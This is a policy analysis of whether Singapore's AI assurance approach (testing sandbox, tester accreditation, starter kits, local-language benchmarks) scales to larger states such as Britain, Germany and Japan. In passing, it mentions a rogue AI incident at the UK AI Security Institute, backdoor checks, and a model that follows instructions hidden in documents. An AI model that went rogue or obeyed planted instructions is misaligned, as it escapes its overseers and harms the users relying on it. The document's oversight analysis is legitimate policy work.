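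A larger state would have to choose participants more formally. If a ministry in London or Berlin invited only the banks it already knew, the others would complain, with reason. The ministry would need an open call, published selection rules, and probably a separate coordinator for each industry. This would take longer than it does in Singapore, where IMDA can phone participants directly.

The UK government reports that its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025, awarded over £500,000 to four teams for new ways to audit AI for bias. That is an average of more than £125,000 per team, over ten times the cost of a 100-hour test. But the British teams developed new methods, while most of Singapore's testers applied methods they already had to real products. A government that wants to know whether existing methods work in a hospital should start with tests like Singapore's, which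 are cheaper.

According to Andrews, the Datasphere Initiative counted 23 countries that were planning AI sandboxes in early 2025. Many of these have a different purpose from Singapore's. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz proposed in the United States in September 2025 would exempt participants from some federal regulations, and Britain was considering a program that would also deal with its own laws. Singapore's sandbox suspends no law, so an agency elsewhere could copy it without waiting for new legislation.

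### Approving testers in a market of hundreds

Singapore's first five accredited firms had all taken part in the pilot, so the Foundation already knew their work. British assessors would know most applicants only from their paperwork. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's assurance market. If each assessment took one person a week and firms had to renew every year, as in Singapore, Britain would need about a dozen assessors. That is probably an overestimate, because many of those companies don't test other people's AI.

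A rejected firm could lose contracts and might go to court, so a larger state would need detailed criteria, an appeals process and assessors with no stake in the result. Meeting these requirements is a bigger obstacle than the cost of staff.

The UK government considered accreditation for its 2025 roadmap and decided that the market wasn't ready. It argued that assurance firms offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and that too few standards existed to judge the firms against. It also decided, for now, against certifying particular processes, such as a bias audit. Similar certification in cybersecurity takes six months to a year on average, and many firms avoid it because of the cost.

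Britain instead plans to create a profession with a code of ethics first, and later to certify or register individuals, perhaps beginning with AI auditors. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, began this work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework among its first-year tasks. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described both as under way but still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and a professional body among the sector's problems.

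Singapore moved faster, though nobody has published evidence that its accredited firms find more faults than their competitors. The narrow scope of its accreditation is a good answer to Britain's main objection, because requirements for one kind of work, such as testing chatbots for data leaks, don't have to fit every assurance firm.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose a version with separate roles. UK AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service, UKAS, would approve firms that met them, and government departments could hire from the approved list. UKAS has some experience in the field because it is already developing accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems. However, checking a company's procedures is different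 from checking whether a tester can break a chatbot.

This proposal would also use an advantage that Singapore lacks, since a large government buys enough AI to give testers regular work. A firm that expects 20 government contracts a year can hire specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that the role would go beyond UK AISI's current remit and require a political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

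### Guides and tests in local languages

IMDA's starter kit is the easiest instrument to borrow because anyone can read it. Another country could also skip much of the piloting and consultation that made it practical, but would still have to change the legal references, replace the Singaporean examples and keep the guide up to date.

It should also check the mathematics, because IMDA's guide understates by a factor of nine the number of prompts needed to detect a very rare failure. Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), is well suited to this. It runs a new Centre for AI Measurement, and NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists methods for quantifying uncertainty among the centre's planned work.

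Larger states have less reason to copy Singapore's software, because UK AISI already gives away Inspect, which several national institutes and independent evaluators use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the standard tool for British testing firms, which would lower the cost of starting such a firm. Moonshot's modest download figures suggest that another free tool would not be enough to persuade companies to test.

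Tests in local languages solve a different problem. In the national institutes' joint tests, the model that graded replies was far less reliable in Japanese than in English. Japan could correct for this because it had native speakers to mark the replies, and a public institute had already written 1,800 questions by hand.

Writing a set of that size for each of the European Union's 24 official languages would take about 25 person-years, or £2.5 million at the rate in the table. Translation alone would be cheaper but would miss differences in law. Germany, for example, bans the public use of Nazi symbols in most circumstances, while American law generally permits it. An American benchmark might classify a request for a swastika poster as offensive but legal, so a German company would need a stricter test.

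This instrument probably depends least on a country's size, since every country has people who know its language and laws. The United States would gain less from tests in English, but a hospital in Texas could use better ones in Spanish. The cost would recur everywhere, because developers can train their models on published questions and someone then has to write new ones.

### An institute inside other organisations

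Most large states have agencies and laboratories that could help a new institute open quickly, as Japan's did for J-AISI. It is harder for the institute to run its own evaluations later, as J-AISI found.

Germany has chosen a similar structure. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI safety and security institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) reports that the institute starts as a virtual institution with a "nucleus" in two agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. The nucleus was working by early August, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August. The institute will evaluate advanced models and advise the government but have no regulatory powers.

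On 27 October the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Japan's experience suggests that this lack of planning is the main danger of a virtual institute. The two agencies will probably lend people and produce useful papers, but the institute may not hire its own evaluators unless someone sets a date and a budget for doing so.

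Pay will matter as well. J-AISI had trouble hiring specialists under civil-service conditions. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of making the German institute a federally owned limited company, with financial flexibility as one consideration. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls for something like a high-performance technology start-up inside the government. That will be hard with staff who belong to two federal agencies.

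Britain also used an existing laboratory for assurance. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reports that the government invested £10.5 million in the centre. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, for which the roadmap had promised £11 million. The announcements don't make clear whether the £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million. If it does, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else. The fund was supposed to take its first applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK still described it as about to open.

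### Whom the larger states cite

Of the larger states' policies discussed here, only Britain's clearly cites Singapore or Japan. In its roadmap, the UK government cites Singapore's assurance pilot as an example of other countries beginning to fund research and development in assurance, but does not propose to copy it. The British fund is for new ways to assure highly capable AI systems, whereas Singapore's pilot paired ordinary companies with testers.

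Pralle and colleagues name UK AISI as an inspiration for Germany's new AI safety institute, and Bitkom wants Germany to follow the British model as closely as possible. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute should pool Germany's capacity to analyse advanced models and promote exchange with other countries. This resembles UK AISI's work much more than it does a program that helps companies find testers for their AI applications, such as a bank's chatbot.

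Japan also uses the British institute as its benchmark for staff, and its governing party wants developers to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before release, as Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) records. J-AISI's small size was never the goal, and a German official who copied the institute would be copying one that is trying to become more like Britain's. J-AISI's guides and Japanese test questions are still worth borrowing.

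The US national institute, CAISI, has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In June 2025 the government gave CAISI a stronger focus on national security and competitiveness, including checks for backdoors and evaluations of AI from rival countries. An American hospital cannot learn from this work whether its own AI application works.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested an American standards agency modelled on FINRA, a body through which the financial industry regulates itself. In *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute deserves more scrutiny*, Kahn (2026) has doubts about the FINRA model but thinks UK AISI might also provide some inspiration for such an agency.

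The European Union relies more on law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Among high-risk applications, the maker of a hiring tool can usually assess its own product, while an AI system in a medical device often needs approval from an outside body. In November 2025 the European Commission announced a 16-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. One reason was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

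### South Korea and Canada

Japan's Cabinet Office grouped South Korea and Canada with Singapore. Both are much larger, so they offer a rough check on whether the approach scales.

Canada's 2024 federal budget gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. That is a little less than the S$50 million Singapore committed to digital trust, though Canada has about seven times as many people. The institute's best-known joint program is the Alignment Project, which it announced with UK AISI in July 2025. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the project's fund is about ¥3 billion. It pays for research on how to keep rapidly improving AI systems under control and in line with human values. This research may prove important, but it doesn't help a Canadian bank test a chatbot.

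South Korea placed its institute in a state research laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. The laboratory may pay some of the costs, so the institute's six technical evaluators are a better guide to its capacity than its budget is. One of the institute's programs red-teams models that handle both images and text.

In both countries, a small institute works with existing research organisations, so that part of the model is not unique to Singapore or Japan. But neither the Alignment Project nor the Korean red teaming does much to create a market in outside testing, and that part of Singapore's approach remains untried at a larger scale. South Korea also has a general AI law, which took effect in January 2026, so a government can evidently have both a small institute and binding rules.

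### The case for frontier testing or binding law first

A large state has a good argument for spending any additional money on testing frontier models, because public money is most useful for tests that no customer will buy. A bank can afford to have its own chatbot tested for leaks, and gains from doing so. But no bank will pay to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although everyone would benefit from the answer.

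Britain's experience supports this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. It also maintains simulated computer networks to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and developers often publish its findings when they release a model. Testers in Singapore's sandbox could not have done this work with a few hundred test cases and no early access.

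Testing frontier AI can itself be dangerous. In August 2026, after an incident with a rogue AI, Kahn asked whether UK AISI was creating new risks. A state that builds a similar institute has to secure its test systems as well as hire good researchers.

The argument for a law starts with UK AISI's dependence on developers' consent, which the interruption of autumn 2026 exposed. Starter kits and accredited testers would not have helped, but a law might help, at least in a market as large as the European Union, which developers can't easily avoid.

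Large governments can also set conditions in their own contracts. In July 2025 the US government ordered that language models bought by federal agencies must be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order was an attempt to influence how developers build models without regulating all of them. A government could require outside test results in the same way.

But application testing meets a different need. Even a perfect evaluation of a frontier model would not have shown whether Changi General Hospital's application misread polyp counts. A national institute has no time to test every hospital's software. A country that tested only frontier models might be better protected against catastrophic misuse, but its hospitals and banks might still not know whether their own systems worked.

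A law doesn't remove this need either. If parliament required hospitals to test their AI before using it, every hospital would need test methods and competent testers at the same time. Europe's delay shows the risk of passing an obligation before the standards are ready. A pilot in the two or three years before a law takes effect would show which requirements companies can meet and at what cost.

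The two kinds of testing compete mainly for skilled people, who are harder to find than money. The five instruments in the table would together cost about £4 million in the first year, or 4% of the £100 million with which Britain started its institute. But while an engineer is helping a retailer test its chatbot, they can't check whether a frontier model can hack into a power company, which is probably more important.

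Dividing these roles among separate organisations would reduce this problem, and Britain has partly done so. In 2026 it moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, while the measurement laboratory runs the centre for assurance methods. Singapore concentrates the roles in IMDA and its foundation, which suits a country where the same few people would have to do most of the work anyway, but a larger state has enough people to divide the work.

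The organisations would still need to share what they find. Germany plans for its institute to pass security findings on to businesses and civil society. If the institute finds that a popular model follows instructions hidden in documents, a hospital using the model should hear about it in time to test its own chatbot.
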